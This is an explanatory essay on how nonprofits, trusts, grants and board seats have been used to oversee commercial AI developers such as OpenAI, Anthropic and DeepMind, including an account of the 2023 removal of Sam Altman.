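# Governance of safety-focused nonprofits that fund or oversee commercial AI developers

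## How a nonprofit or trust can hold power over an AI company

People who said they wanted to make artificial intelligence safe founded, financed or supervised several of the companies that now build the most capable AI systems. Some of them also looked for legal ways to hold the companies to that aim. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit in 2015. That nonprofit, called the OpenAI Foundation since October 2025, still appoints the directors of the for-profit company that sells the products. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave the power to elect most of its board to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Others have tried grants with conditions, single board seats and published safety tests. All these arrangements rest on ordinary company and charity law, which is the source of many of their weaknesses.

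### Votes and money

A company's shareholders elect a board of directors. The directors appoint and can dismiss the chief executive and have the final say over the business, while the chief executive and staff run it day to day. Shareholders do not give orders to management. If they dislike a decision, they can sell their shares, vote for different directors, or in some circumstances sue. Whoever has enough votes to choose the board therefore indirectly controls the company.

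An ordinary share carries both a vote and economic rights, which are claims on dividends and on the proceeds if the company is sold. A company can separate the two by creating several classes of stock in its founding document, which Delaware law calls the certificate of incorporation. Founders have long used this to sell most of a company while keeping most of the votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, against about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. At Anthropic, the seven co-founders hold, through a company of their own, a single share that carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and no economic rights.

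A charity or trust can use the same technique to hold votes in a company even if it owns little or none of it. How secure those votes are depends on the rules for changing the company's certificate of incorporation, since holders of new voting stock could outvote the charity or trust. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the company needs the Foundation's written approval to issue most new stock that can vote on directors.

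### Who owes what to whom

Directors and trustees have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for a person, a company or a purpose. The entity's legal form determines whom or what they must serve and who can sue them if they fail.

In an ordinary Delaware corporation, the directors must try to increase the company's long-term value for its stockholders. They may look after workers, customers or the public only so far as this serves that end (Greco and Guarnera, 2026, *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*). A board that gave up large profits for public safety would have to defend the choice as good for stockholders in the long run.

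A charity has no owners. Its founding document sets its purpose, and its directors must use everything it holds for that purpose, including any power over a company. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General describes the nonprofit board's duties as owed to the organisation, its mission and its public beneficiaries. Members of the public ordinarily cannot sue over a breach of such duties. The state attorney general sues in their place. In California, that office has primary responsibility for supervising charitable assets, including those of out-of-state nonprofits.

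The attorneys general of Delaware and California used this authority when OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, reviewed the plans for more than a year before her office issued a statement of no objection, described in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). By then OpenAI had changed the plan and accepted conditions. *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a group of critics called Not For Private Gain, counts 20 of them. The group explains that the nonprofit's continued control mattered so much because an attorney general supervises charities, and has this kind of authority over a company's conduct only so far as a charity controls the company. With the nonprofit as a minority investor, only stockholders would have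 had a remedy if the company disregarded its mission.

A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose certificate of incorporation states a public purpose. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company, OpenAI Group, are both Delaware PBCs. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated public benefit.

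This duty is hard to enforce. Under the statute, directors do not owe it to the people affected or to the intended beneficiaries, so someone injured by a reckless product may have other claims but cannot sue the directors for balancing interests badly. Stockholders can sue if together they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a company listed on a national stock exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth. OpenAI's *Our structure* values a 26% stake in OpenAI Group at about $130 billion as of October 2025, so 2% of the unlisted company is worth about $10 billion. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, so its investors need only $2 million of stock. Even if stockholders sue, the directors win if their decision was informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

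A July 2026 case shows how far that protection goes. MPower Financing, a PBC short of cash, had accepted money from two of its lenders on terms that let them raise their combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Stockholders sued the directors who approved the deal. In a change of control, directors of an ordinary company must seek the best price for stockholders. Delaware's Court of Chancery held that PBC directors need not pursue price alone. It dismissed the suit because the stockholders conceded that the directors were independent and challenged only their search for a better price. The ruling, as Greco and Guarnera describe it, helps a board that wants to forgo revenue for safety's sake. But PBC status does little to compel such caution, because a board that favors revenue gets the same deference, and only stockholders can sue, who have little reason to go to court for lower profits.

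In most trusts, trustees hold property for identifiable people, who can take them to court. The trustees of a purpose trust hold property to achieve an aim instead, so somebody else must be able to enforce the trust. Delaware's statute, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, lets the trust's terms name an enforcer, and the Court of Chancery can appoint one if nobody fills the role. The terms can also give one person the exclusive right to sue. Unless the terms say otherwise, someone with only a general public interest in the aim cannot ask the court to appoint an enforcer.

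Morley, Berger and Simmerman, outside lawyers who helped design Anthropic's Trust, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the company may enforce it, as may groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. They do not list an attorney general or the public. If the trustees neglect the mission, then, the right to hold them to account lies with the company they oversee and its investors.

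### Four levers

Outsiders have tried to influence AI developers by attaching conditions to funding, obtaining the right to appoint directors, holding a contractual veto over particular decisions, and publishing the results of outside assessments.

A donor or investor can ask for something in return for money, such as a board seat, a research programme or a promise to let others test the models. The donor has the most leverage before paying and while the company has no other source of money. Paying in instalments preserves some of that leverage, provided the donor can find out whether the company has kept its word and is willing to stop paying if it has not. When this leverage fails, it is usually because the company can turn to richer investors. Mowshowitz (2026) puts the money Anthropic had raised at $141 billion, with $131 billion still on hand, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary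 on the company's stock market filing. Even a $100 million grant would be less than 0.1% of that reserve.

The right to appoint directors gives a nonprofit or trust more power over the company, because the board can dismiss the chief executive. But the nonprofit or trust cannot give the directors instructions, because they owe their duties to the company and must use their own judgment. It therefore needs candidates who understand the technology and care about its aim, the right to remove directors as well as appoint them, and news of trouble early enough to act on it.

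Overlapping boards can make this right ineffective. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the board of OpenAI Group, and Not For Private Gain argued that the Foundation's power to hire and fire directors means nothing if they are loyal mainly to the company. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law, made a similar point in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), saying that for people in both seats "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Delays in filling board seats can also weaken a trust's control. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, noted in October 2026 that one of the Trust's four seats on Anthropic's board had been empty since May. That left the Trust's appointees with three of six votes, and the chief executive could break a tie.

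A contractual veto is narrower but faster to use, because its holder does not have to replace anyone. Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General, the Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board has a right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. To use this veto well, the committee must learn of decisions before the company carries them out and be able to judge them. For a frontier AI model, it needs people who can interpret the test results and who do not report to the executives seeking approval.

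Under the agreement, the committee's chair may attend every meeting of the company's board and receives the board's regular information. The company must lend the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides any dispute over what is reasonable. However, borrowed staff still have their careers at the company. Outsiders also cannot easily tell what the veto covers because, as Not For Private Gain observed, part of its definition is in documents that OpenAI has not published. Managers who wanted to avoid the committee could argue that a decision was commercial. Stokel-Walker reports that, under OpenAI's internal safety framework, the chief executive or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so a committee that objects will probably be contradicting a judgment that management has already made.

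Outside assessors test a model or examine a company's safety practices and publish what they find. They cannot stop the company themselves, so they rely on customers, investors, regulators or the company's own staff to react. They need early access, technical skill, an income that does not depend on the company, and the freedom to publish without its consent. A company can frustrate them by delaying access, insisting on confidentiality or choosing a friendlier assessor. The Delaware Code requires little disclosure. A PBC must report on its public benefit to its stockholders every two years but need not show the report to anyone else. The company can choose to require publication or third-party certification in its certificate or bylaws.

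Any of these powers works only if managers believe the holder would use it. Managers who expect a veto may never propose anything that would draw one, so a power can work without leaving evidence. Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the OpenAI nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. That inference is open to doubt, since outsiders can tell an effective power from one that nobody dares to use only if the holder publishes what it reviewed and what it changed.

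### A disagreement, worked through

Suppose two companies each plan to release a new model on Friday, and on Tuesday each company's overseers conclude that its model is too dangerous. One company answers to a foundation that owns 26% of the company's economic value and appoints all seven directors. The other answers to a trust that owns none of the economic value and elects four of the seven directors. The foundation resembles OpenAI's at the time of its restructuring, and the trust resembles the one in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public. In this example, neither the foundation nor the trust has a contractual veto, so neither can cancel the release directly.

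The foundation can ask the board to postpone the release. If the directors refuse, it can remove all seven and appoint seven others by Wednesday night. The new board can then postpone the release or dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's other stockholders may respond by removing directors with a two-thirds vote, though they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The foundation's stake makes its appointees hard to remove, because if votes follow shares, the owners of the other 74% would need about nine-tenths of their votes to do it against the foundation's wishes.

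The foundation's stake also gives it a reason to hesitate before postponing a release. A 26% stake in a company worth $500 billion is worth $130 billion. If the postponement lowers the share price by a tenth, the foundation loses $13 billion meant for its charitable programmes. Its directors could sincerely persuade themselves that the mission favours release. And if six of the seven company directors also sit on the foundation's board, they would have to vote to remove themselves from the company's board.

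The trust loses nothing when the share price falls, but it has a thinner margin. Its four directors can postpone the release only if all four agree, because a single defector gives management a majority. The trustees can replace a defector but have no control over the other three seats. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays TechCrunch, a committee of Anthropic's board can reject the Trust's choice for a designated one of its four seats, or its removal of that director without cause, and put the question to an employee vote. If the defector holds that seat and the committee objects, the employees, many of whom own shares, decide whether the trust has a majority.

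The trustees also have to learn about a dangerous release in time to act. According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic's trustees can request information, but the company may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidences. Kevin Frazier, who directs a law and AI programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate for management to defer to the board on the release of a dangerous model. Four determined directors could still bring the decision to the board, which has authority over the whole business, but they would have to know about the release beforehand.

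Whichever body prevails, its directors still need people to run the company. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit used its formal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees revolted and investors pressed for his return. Four days later he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

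## Early attempts to gain influence over DeepMind and OpenAI

In the 2010s, people worried about advanced AI tried to gain influence over the two laboratories they thought most likely to build it. The founders of DeepMind, a London company, got Google to promise an ethics board when they sold the company to Google in 2014. In 2017, Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, backed OpenAI with $30 million and received a seat on its board.

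### DeepMind's ethics board

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical program that could do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. Google bought the company in January 2014 for about $600 million. Hodson writes in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for the magazine 1843, that Hassabis did not need to sell, because DeepMind had cash and a plan to pay for its research by designing games. But he wanted Google's money and computing power, and he spent much of 2013 negotiating terms that would let DeepMind run itself.

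*Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) reported that Google's deal to buy DeepMind included an ethics board. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, later told The Guardian that as far as he knew, Google had not made the highest offer. He said DeepMind chose Google partly because it promised a "neutral ethics and safety board", though he had not seen the details of the negotiations. If he was right, the founders gave up money for the promise, and they asked for it when Google most wanted something from them.

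Google and DeepMind did not confirm the board's existence when they announced the sale. In January 2016 Hassabis said the board had convened, was internal, and had so far mainly served to educate its members. A year later a spokesperson told The Guardian that DeepMind needed independent experts from outside AI, who would take time to learn the field. The company still refused to name the members or say what they discussed. Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who had argued that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, defended the board's silence, saying that a body concerned with long-term issues should do its work well rather than quickly. His argument is a reasonable defence of working slowly, but it does little to justify secrecy, because outsiders could not check whether the board was neutral or whether Google listened to it.

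A person familiar with the sale told Hodson for his article that Google and DeepMind had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement setting out the board's powers, drawn up by senior London barristers. Under its terms, the board would control DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind might create it, and Google could not unilaterally take over the company's intellectual property. A second source said all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind declined to answer detailed questions about the agreement.

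On this account, the founders had something close to a veto over AGI, the asset Google most wanted to own. But researchers have no agreed test for AGI, so Google could have argued that any particular system fell short. The founders' seats also fit poorly with Tallinn's description of a neutral board. Unless outsiders outnumbered them, the board did more to protect the founders from Google than to keep the public safe from DeepMind.

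DeepMind's health division had a more open arrangement. Suleyman set up an Independent Review Panel of unpaid outsiders, including the editor of the medical journal The Lancet, who could speak publicly about the division's work with British hospitals. One member, Mike Bracken, quit in December 2017. According to people familiar with the event, he feared the panel was for show, and Suleyman had scoffed when Bracken asked for the powers of a non-executive director (an outside member of a company's board). DeepMind said it did not recall the exchange. Julian Huppert, who led the panel, thought its freedom to speak made it a more radical form of governance than Bracken had expected.

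In November 2018 Google announced that it would absorb the division. DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. Suleyman had written in 2016 that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts, products or services. The takeover put that promise in doubt, though DeepMind said contracts would move to Google only with the hospitals' consent. The panel's members could criticise the takeover but had no power to stop it.

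### The founders' bid for independence

Meanwhile, DeepMind's leaders were looking for firmer protection. The Wall Street Journal's *Google AI Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Gain More Autonomy* reported in May 2021 that Google had ended years of negotiations with them the month before. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind nonprofits use (Singh, 2021, *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*). The founders wanted autonomy because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Google Turns Down DeepMind’s Autonomy Bid*. Google instead arranged for an ethics board made up mostly of its own executives to review DeepMind's work.

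Google had little reason to agree. It owned all of DeepMind's shares and covered its losses, which Hodson puts at £282 million for 2017. That year DeepMind spent £200 million on staff and billed other companies in the group only £54 million. The founders had sold their votes in 2014 and had only informal influence left. Google valued the good publicity DeepMind brought, and many researchers felt more loyal to Hassabis than to the parent company, so Google risked losing them to competitors if he left. Leaving early would have been expensive for Hassabis too. A source close to DeepMind told Hodson that the parent company had delayed by two years the date when the founders could leave with their full payment from the sale. Hodson estimated the value of Hassabis's stock at around £100 million.

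In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to speed up its work and catch up with rivals (Alba and Love, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, 2023). Hassabis ran the combined unit until August 2026, when he stepped down as chief executive and became its chairman (Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026). If Hodson was right that DeepMind's independence rested partly on its researchers' loyalty to Hassabis, that independence depended partly on Hassabis keeping his position.

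A dispute over military work in 2026 tested how much influence DeepMind's own staff still had. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Alex Turner, who was a research scientist at the company, recounts a campaign against a contract that would let the United States military use Google's AI. The company had once promised that its AI would never be used in weapons. Turner sent a proposal to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Turner's longer essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind*, says the proposal stalled until Google signed a deal with no restrictions against autonomous weapons or mass surveillance by AI.

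*Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a commentary on Turner's resignation, says that Hassabis sold DeepMind on the condition that nothing like this would happen. But the agreement Hodson described covered only AGI, so a contract for present-day models could well have fallen outside it, even if the ethics board still existed and was willing to act.

### Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board

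OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit when it approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed a different arrangement, which the two announced in March 2017. OpenAI would receive $10 million a year for three years to spend as it saw fit, and Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board. Karnofsky and one other director would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), Open Philanthropy's public explanation of the grant, specifies that the grant was not an investment and gave Open Philanthropy no equity.

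Open Philanthropy cared more about gaining influence over OpenAI than about what its grant would pay for. It thought general support for OpenAI would probably do some good in itself, but wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on" the benefits of the partnership. It reasoned that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. In its view, only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly had top researchers, produced leading research and explicitly aimed to build such AI. A funder close to one of them could encourage safety research there, make that research more respectable elsewhere, and be better placed to react to surprises. Open Philanthropy said it was willing to pay a lot for a small chance of a very large effect.

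Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. He expected to argue for more research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend), close analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research. He also planned to watch a disagreement about how widely to share AI. OpenAI had launched with the idea that AI should be spread as widely as possible, but Open Philanthropy thought developers might need to keep some breakthroughs secure to prevent accidents and misuse. By 2017 OpenAI had moved towards that view and Open Philanthropy no longer saw a clear disagreement, though it expected that others might arise.

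The grant page also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Elsewhere on the page, Open Philanthropy wrote that it had relied in large part on its technical advisers' views when it chose OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading organisations. It did not say which advisers it had relied on, but at least two of its advisers worked for OpenAI, which received the grant. A reader has to connect two distant passages to notice this.

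The seat gave Karnofsky access but little formal power. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* lists eight directors for 2020, three of whom, including Sam Altman, helped run OpenAI. Karnofsky would have needed four of the other seven to carry a vote. Open Philanthropy also had little financial leverage. It preferred not to provide too large a share of any grantee's budget, partly to keep the grantee from depending on it. It was comfortable with this grant because OpenAI had significant money from other sources, which meant OpenAI could afford to lose the grant if the two fell out.

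The personal ties became a conflict of interest when Dario and Daniela Amodei left to found Anthropic. In *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, Willison quotes a November 2023 newspaper report that the scientist who left in 2021 to form Anthropic had first gone to the board with other researchers to try to have Altman removed. The report cites three people familiar with the attempt. Karnofsky was then a director and was married to Daniela Amodei. If the report is right, the director whom Open Philanthropy had placed on the board to watch over safety was not a disinterested judge of a serious complaint about the chief executive.

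Karnofsky resigned in the autumn of 2021, citing the potential conflict created by his wife's role at Anthropic. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, had joined the board that September and was still a member during the 2023 dispute. But the grant page mentions a seat only for Karnofsky and does not mention any right for Open Philanthropy to name his successor. The payments were due to end after three years. Open Philanthropy had bought temporary access to OpenAI's decisions, and after Karnofsky left, it had no representative on the board and no further instalments to withhold.

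Karnofsky defended the grant on the Dwarkesh Podcast, in an interview recorded before the 2023 dispute. He said that the seat had let Open Philanthropy help with OpenAI's governance "at a crucial early time". He also rejected the charge that OpenAI had made the world worse, arguing that it had set some important precedents and probably cared more about AI risk than the company that would otherwise have taken its place. He did not identify a decision that his presence on the board had changed. This omission matters because Open Philanthropy's first question for reviewing the grant had been whether the partnership made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did. It does not prove that the grant failed, since directors usually exert their influence in confidential meetings.

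### The argument over influence from within

People who favour funding or joining a leading developer usually believe that somebody will build very powerful AI whether or not cautious people take part. They therefore want cautious people involved when the developer decides what to build and how to test it, and they expect those people to improve its everyday practices. If one company is going to lead, they would prefer one whose managers take the danger seriously.

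Karnofsky gave a detailed version of this case in the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025. He had joined Anthropic that January (Fortune, 2025), and his wife's shares in the company gave him a large financial interest in its success. He argued that a company at the frontier can reduce risk in ways that outsiders cannot. It can develop safety measures cheap enough for competitors to copy, such as filters that make it harder to trick a model into giving dangerous help. It can attract talented staff by being more responsible than its rivals, which puts pressure on them to improve. It can also study the most capable models, because it has them, and tell the world what they can do.

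Critics object that giving AI developers money and talented staff speeds up the race. As one developer advances, its competitors hurry too, which leaves everyone less time to learn how to make the technology safe. Even $10 million a year pays for more experiments, any of which might produce the result that attracts much larger investors. Karnofsky partly agrees. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that, all else being equal, faster progress is bad because it leaves less time to prepare.

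He replied that the race does not depend on people like him. He told 80,000 Hours that many of those building AI do not believe in the danger or do not care about it, so they would not slow down if others did. If Anthropic withdrew, he said, its competitors would celebrate and hire the people who wanted to stay at the frontier. He expected progress to slow only slightly if everyone who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies, and he thought the harm from losing their influence would outweigh the benefit of the delay.

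This reply is more convincing for 2025 than for 2017. When Open Philanthropy made its grant, it could name only two organisations that clearly met its description of a leading developer, and a third that might. With so few developers, one funder's choice could have affected the pace more. The number of competitors has grown since, partly because people worried about safety founded Anthropic. Anyone who joins a race because it is already crowded also makes it more crowded for the next person considering the same argument.

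Defenders of the grant can plausibly argue that, given its size, it did little to speed up OpenAI, which would have found the money elsewhere, perhaps by raising funds a little sooner. But a grant that OpenAI could replace also gave Open Philanthropy little leverage, so it had to rely on persuasion through Karnofsky's weekly visits and his seat on the board.

Another objection is that a safety-minded funder lends the developer credibility. The blogger Hoffman (2017) made this point in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, within weeks of the grant. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, yet he doubted that the sum meant much to OpenAI. He concluded that OpenAI was really getting a public endorsement from a leading funder of safety work.

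In return, Open Philanthropy wanted greater legitimacy for AI safety work, which many AI researchers did not take seriously in 2017. Its grant page lists this among the expected benefits. An association with OpenAI could help young researchers study alignment without harming their careers. OpenAI gained an endorsement as soon as the grant became public, but Open Philanthropy had to wait to see whether OpenAI's conduct would justify it. DeepMind's ethics board carried a similar risk because it could reassure people who had no way of knowing what it did.

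Critics also argue that involvement compromises the funder. A funder with a board seat will find it hard to criticise the company publicly, because its director must keep the company's secrets. Friendships, marriages and shares make criticism harder still. Open Philanthropy owned no part of OpenAI, but its executive director was about to marry into the family of a senior researcher there, a conflict that remained even though it was disclosed.

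Karnofsky conceded to 80,000 Hours that concern about his family's stake in Anthropic was "totally legitimate" and said that people should not simply trust him or anyone else at an AI company. He said they should weigh the arguments and allow for the speaker's interests, as they should with people who have an ideology to defend. This is sound advice for judging a public argument, but it helps less in judging a director or an ethics board, because they make the important decisions in private and outsiders seldom see the reasons. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, similarly said that people often lack the information to tell whether a company's actions are reasonable.

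"Ten people on the inside", an essay published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes a version of the argument for ordinary employees. It describes how a handful of safety-minded staff could make a large difference at a company that otherwise cares little about safety. Karnofsky thought the idea legitimate but limited. He suggested that eight or nine of every ten talented people who care about safety should work for the most responsible company they can find, and the rest elsewhere. If more than half joined the worst companies, being careful would no longer help a company recruit. He also warned that companies tend to replace departing safety staff with other researchers they already employ, so a newcomer may add less than it seems. His impression was that people who had joined the companies that needed them most were more often disappointed. Turner's account of trying to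 stop the Pentagon deal fits that pattern, though it is one person's story and he was opposing a contract, not doing safety research.

The histories of DeepMind and OpenAI are better evidence of how long influence lasts than of whether it makes AI safer. DeepMind's founders won a promise from Google before the sale but failed to win more once Google owned the company. Karnofsky kept his seat on OpenAI's board until his family ties made it untenable. Neither the ethics board nor Karnofsky is reported to have tried to stop a particular AI system in those years, so it is hard to know what would have happened if they had. No one can observe how OpenAI would have developed without Karnofsky, or how DeepMind would have developed under an owner that had promised nothing. The public evidence does not settle whether these early efforts led both laboratories to take safety more seriously or mainly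 made them look responsible.

Karnofsky has lost some confidence in special governance structures. He told 80,000 Hours that about five years earlier he had been "kind of desperate" for something solid to work on, and that a company structured so that it could sacrifice profit had seemed hard to undo. He has since put more weight on how such structures can go wrong and provoke a backlash. He now prefers safety measures cheap enough for companies to adopt willingly, but does not think these will be enough. As far as he can tell, the risk from AI cannot become low unless governments set rules that every company has to follow.

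## OpenAI's nonprofit board and the removal of Sam Altman in 2023

Karnofsky had one vote on OpenAI's board. The full board could dismiss the chief executive, and no shareholder could overrule it. On 17 November 2023, four of its six directors dismissed Sam Altman, and four days later they agreed to reinstate him.

Most of the people involved in the days around Altman's removal have since described them under oath. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and later started a competing AI company, sued Altman and OpenAI, and the case went to trial in 2026. Many observers concluded in 2023 that the board had legal power but no practical power, and the testimony makes it possible to check that conclusion.

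### The Charter and the profit cap

In 2018, three years after its founders set it up as a charity, OpenAI published a Charter that defined AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It gave its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and said it would consider the mission fulfilled even if its work only helped others achieve this. It also wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", though, as with any charity, members of the public could not have sued to enforce that duty.

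The Charter's most unusual promise was that OpenAI would stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. OpenAI feared that developers close to AGI would compete so hard that they had no time for safety precautions. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", and OpenAI would work out the details case by case.

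OpenAI alone would decide whether a competitor was careful enough and close enough, and a developer that considers itself the most careful will seldom find that anyone else qualifies. The Charter also committed OpenAI to staying "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", so it had to keep competing until it decided to stop. In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that left out the promise to stop competing (Euronews, 2026), though the Charter was still on its website in June.

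Donations did not cover the cost of the computers. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, was asked at the trial whether it could have built powerful AI without large amounts of capital. He said "It’s the difference between an ant and a cat", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. In 2019 OpenAI therefore created a for-profit company beneath the charity. Investors and employees could receive a share of its profits up to a fixed limit, and anything above the limit would go to the nonprofit. For the first investors the limit was 100 times their investment, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion.

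OpenAI explained in its 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* that without a cap on investors' returns, it might try to capture value "without bound" and risk releasing something catastrophically dangerous. The cap addresses that temptation only when profits are enormous. Under a 100-fold cap, an investor whose $10 million has grown to $200 million still has $800 million to gain, and until reaching the cap wants more profit just as much as a shareholder in any other company. In 2023 OpenAI's profits were far below the level at which the cap would apply, so it did little to reduce commercial pressure on the company. OpenAI gave up the cap in its 2025 restructuring.

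### What the directors could and could not do

The nonprofit controlled the for-profit company through another company it owned. Investors bought rights to profits but could not vote on the nonprofit's directors, who chose their own successors. The directors could dismiss the chief executive without proving misconduct. Musk's lawyers paid David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to testify about nonprofit governance. He told the jury that selecting and evaluating the chief executive is one of a nonprofit board's most important responsibilities, and that the board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra.

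Despite this authority, the directors were part-time and had no staff of their own to investigate what managers told them. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, testified that the structure depended on OpenAI's leaders keeping the board informed. Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, learned about the launch of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. She testified that this did not surprise her, because she was used to the board not being well informed (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026).

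The directors also had little influence over Microsoft, which paid for most of the work. Microsoft invested $13 billion in the for-profit company over five years and supplied much of its computing power. It had no vote on the board, but the nonprofit had no other backer that could quickly replace it. Employees held shares whose value depended on the for-profit company's growth, and the outside directors held none.

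### How the directors decided

At the start of 2023 the board had nine members. Three left during the year, including Shivon Zilis, who had served since 2020. Local News Matters (2026) describes her relationship with Musk as close and complicated. The remaining six were Altman, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley, Greg Brockman (the company's president and the board's chairman), and Adam D'Angelo (who ran the question-and-answer site Quora).

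Sutskever had considered replacing Altman for at least a year. Musk's lawyers questioned him under oath in October 2025, and a reader of the forum LessWrong posted parts of the record as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. He agreed that he had been waiting for a time when most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". That time came when departures in 2023 reduced the board from nine members to six. He then needed only the three outside directors to form a majority, instead of four allies.

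The three outside directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he prepared a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it to them in an email that would disappear after they read it. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman, if he learned of the discussions, "would just find a way to make them disappear". He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

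Most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo about Altman came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever believed what she told him and did not check it with the other people concerned. For example, he wrote that the start-up investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out of an earlier job for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this after hearing it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. The memo suggested several people for the directors to interview, but he did not know whether anyone had contacted them. He later said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

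### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Brockman from the board. They announced that Altman had been "not consistently candid" with them and made Murati interim chief executive (Robison, 2023, *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO*). The announcement gave no example of this lack of candor. Brockman resigned as president the same day. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had no warning. He later testified that he could not get a clear explanation from the directors and that the affair looked to him like "amateur city".

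Over the weekend the company's executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent, and putting it even more directly than that. Employees took the remark as proof that the directors were reckless. But her reasoning followed from the Charter, under which OpenAI existed to benefit humanity and might have to stop competing altogether. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would have been right, but he did not think OpenAI was in them.

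The directors also briefly discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had made the first approach. He remembered a call in which Dario and Daniela Amodei expressed excitement but raised practical obstacles, after which the idea lapsed. He opposed the merger and recalled Toner as the director most in favour. The proposal broadly resembled the Charter's promise to help a safer competitor that was close to AGI, but Sutskever described no finding that Anthropic was. The merger would have put OpenAI under former employees who had left after disagreements with its management, which its staff were unlikely to welcome.

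Altman, Brockman and Microsoft spent the weekend negotiating with the four directors without success, according to Fortune (2023). On Sunday the board wrote that removing Altman was "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI". The Verge (2026) reported from evidence in the lawsuit that Murati, the interim chief executive, texted Nadella that she was "not putting [her] name on this", apparently referring to that statement. That night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video-streaming company Twitch.

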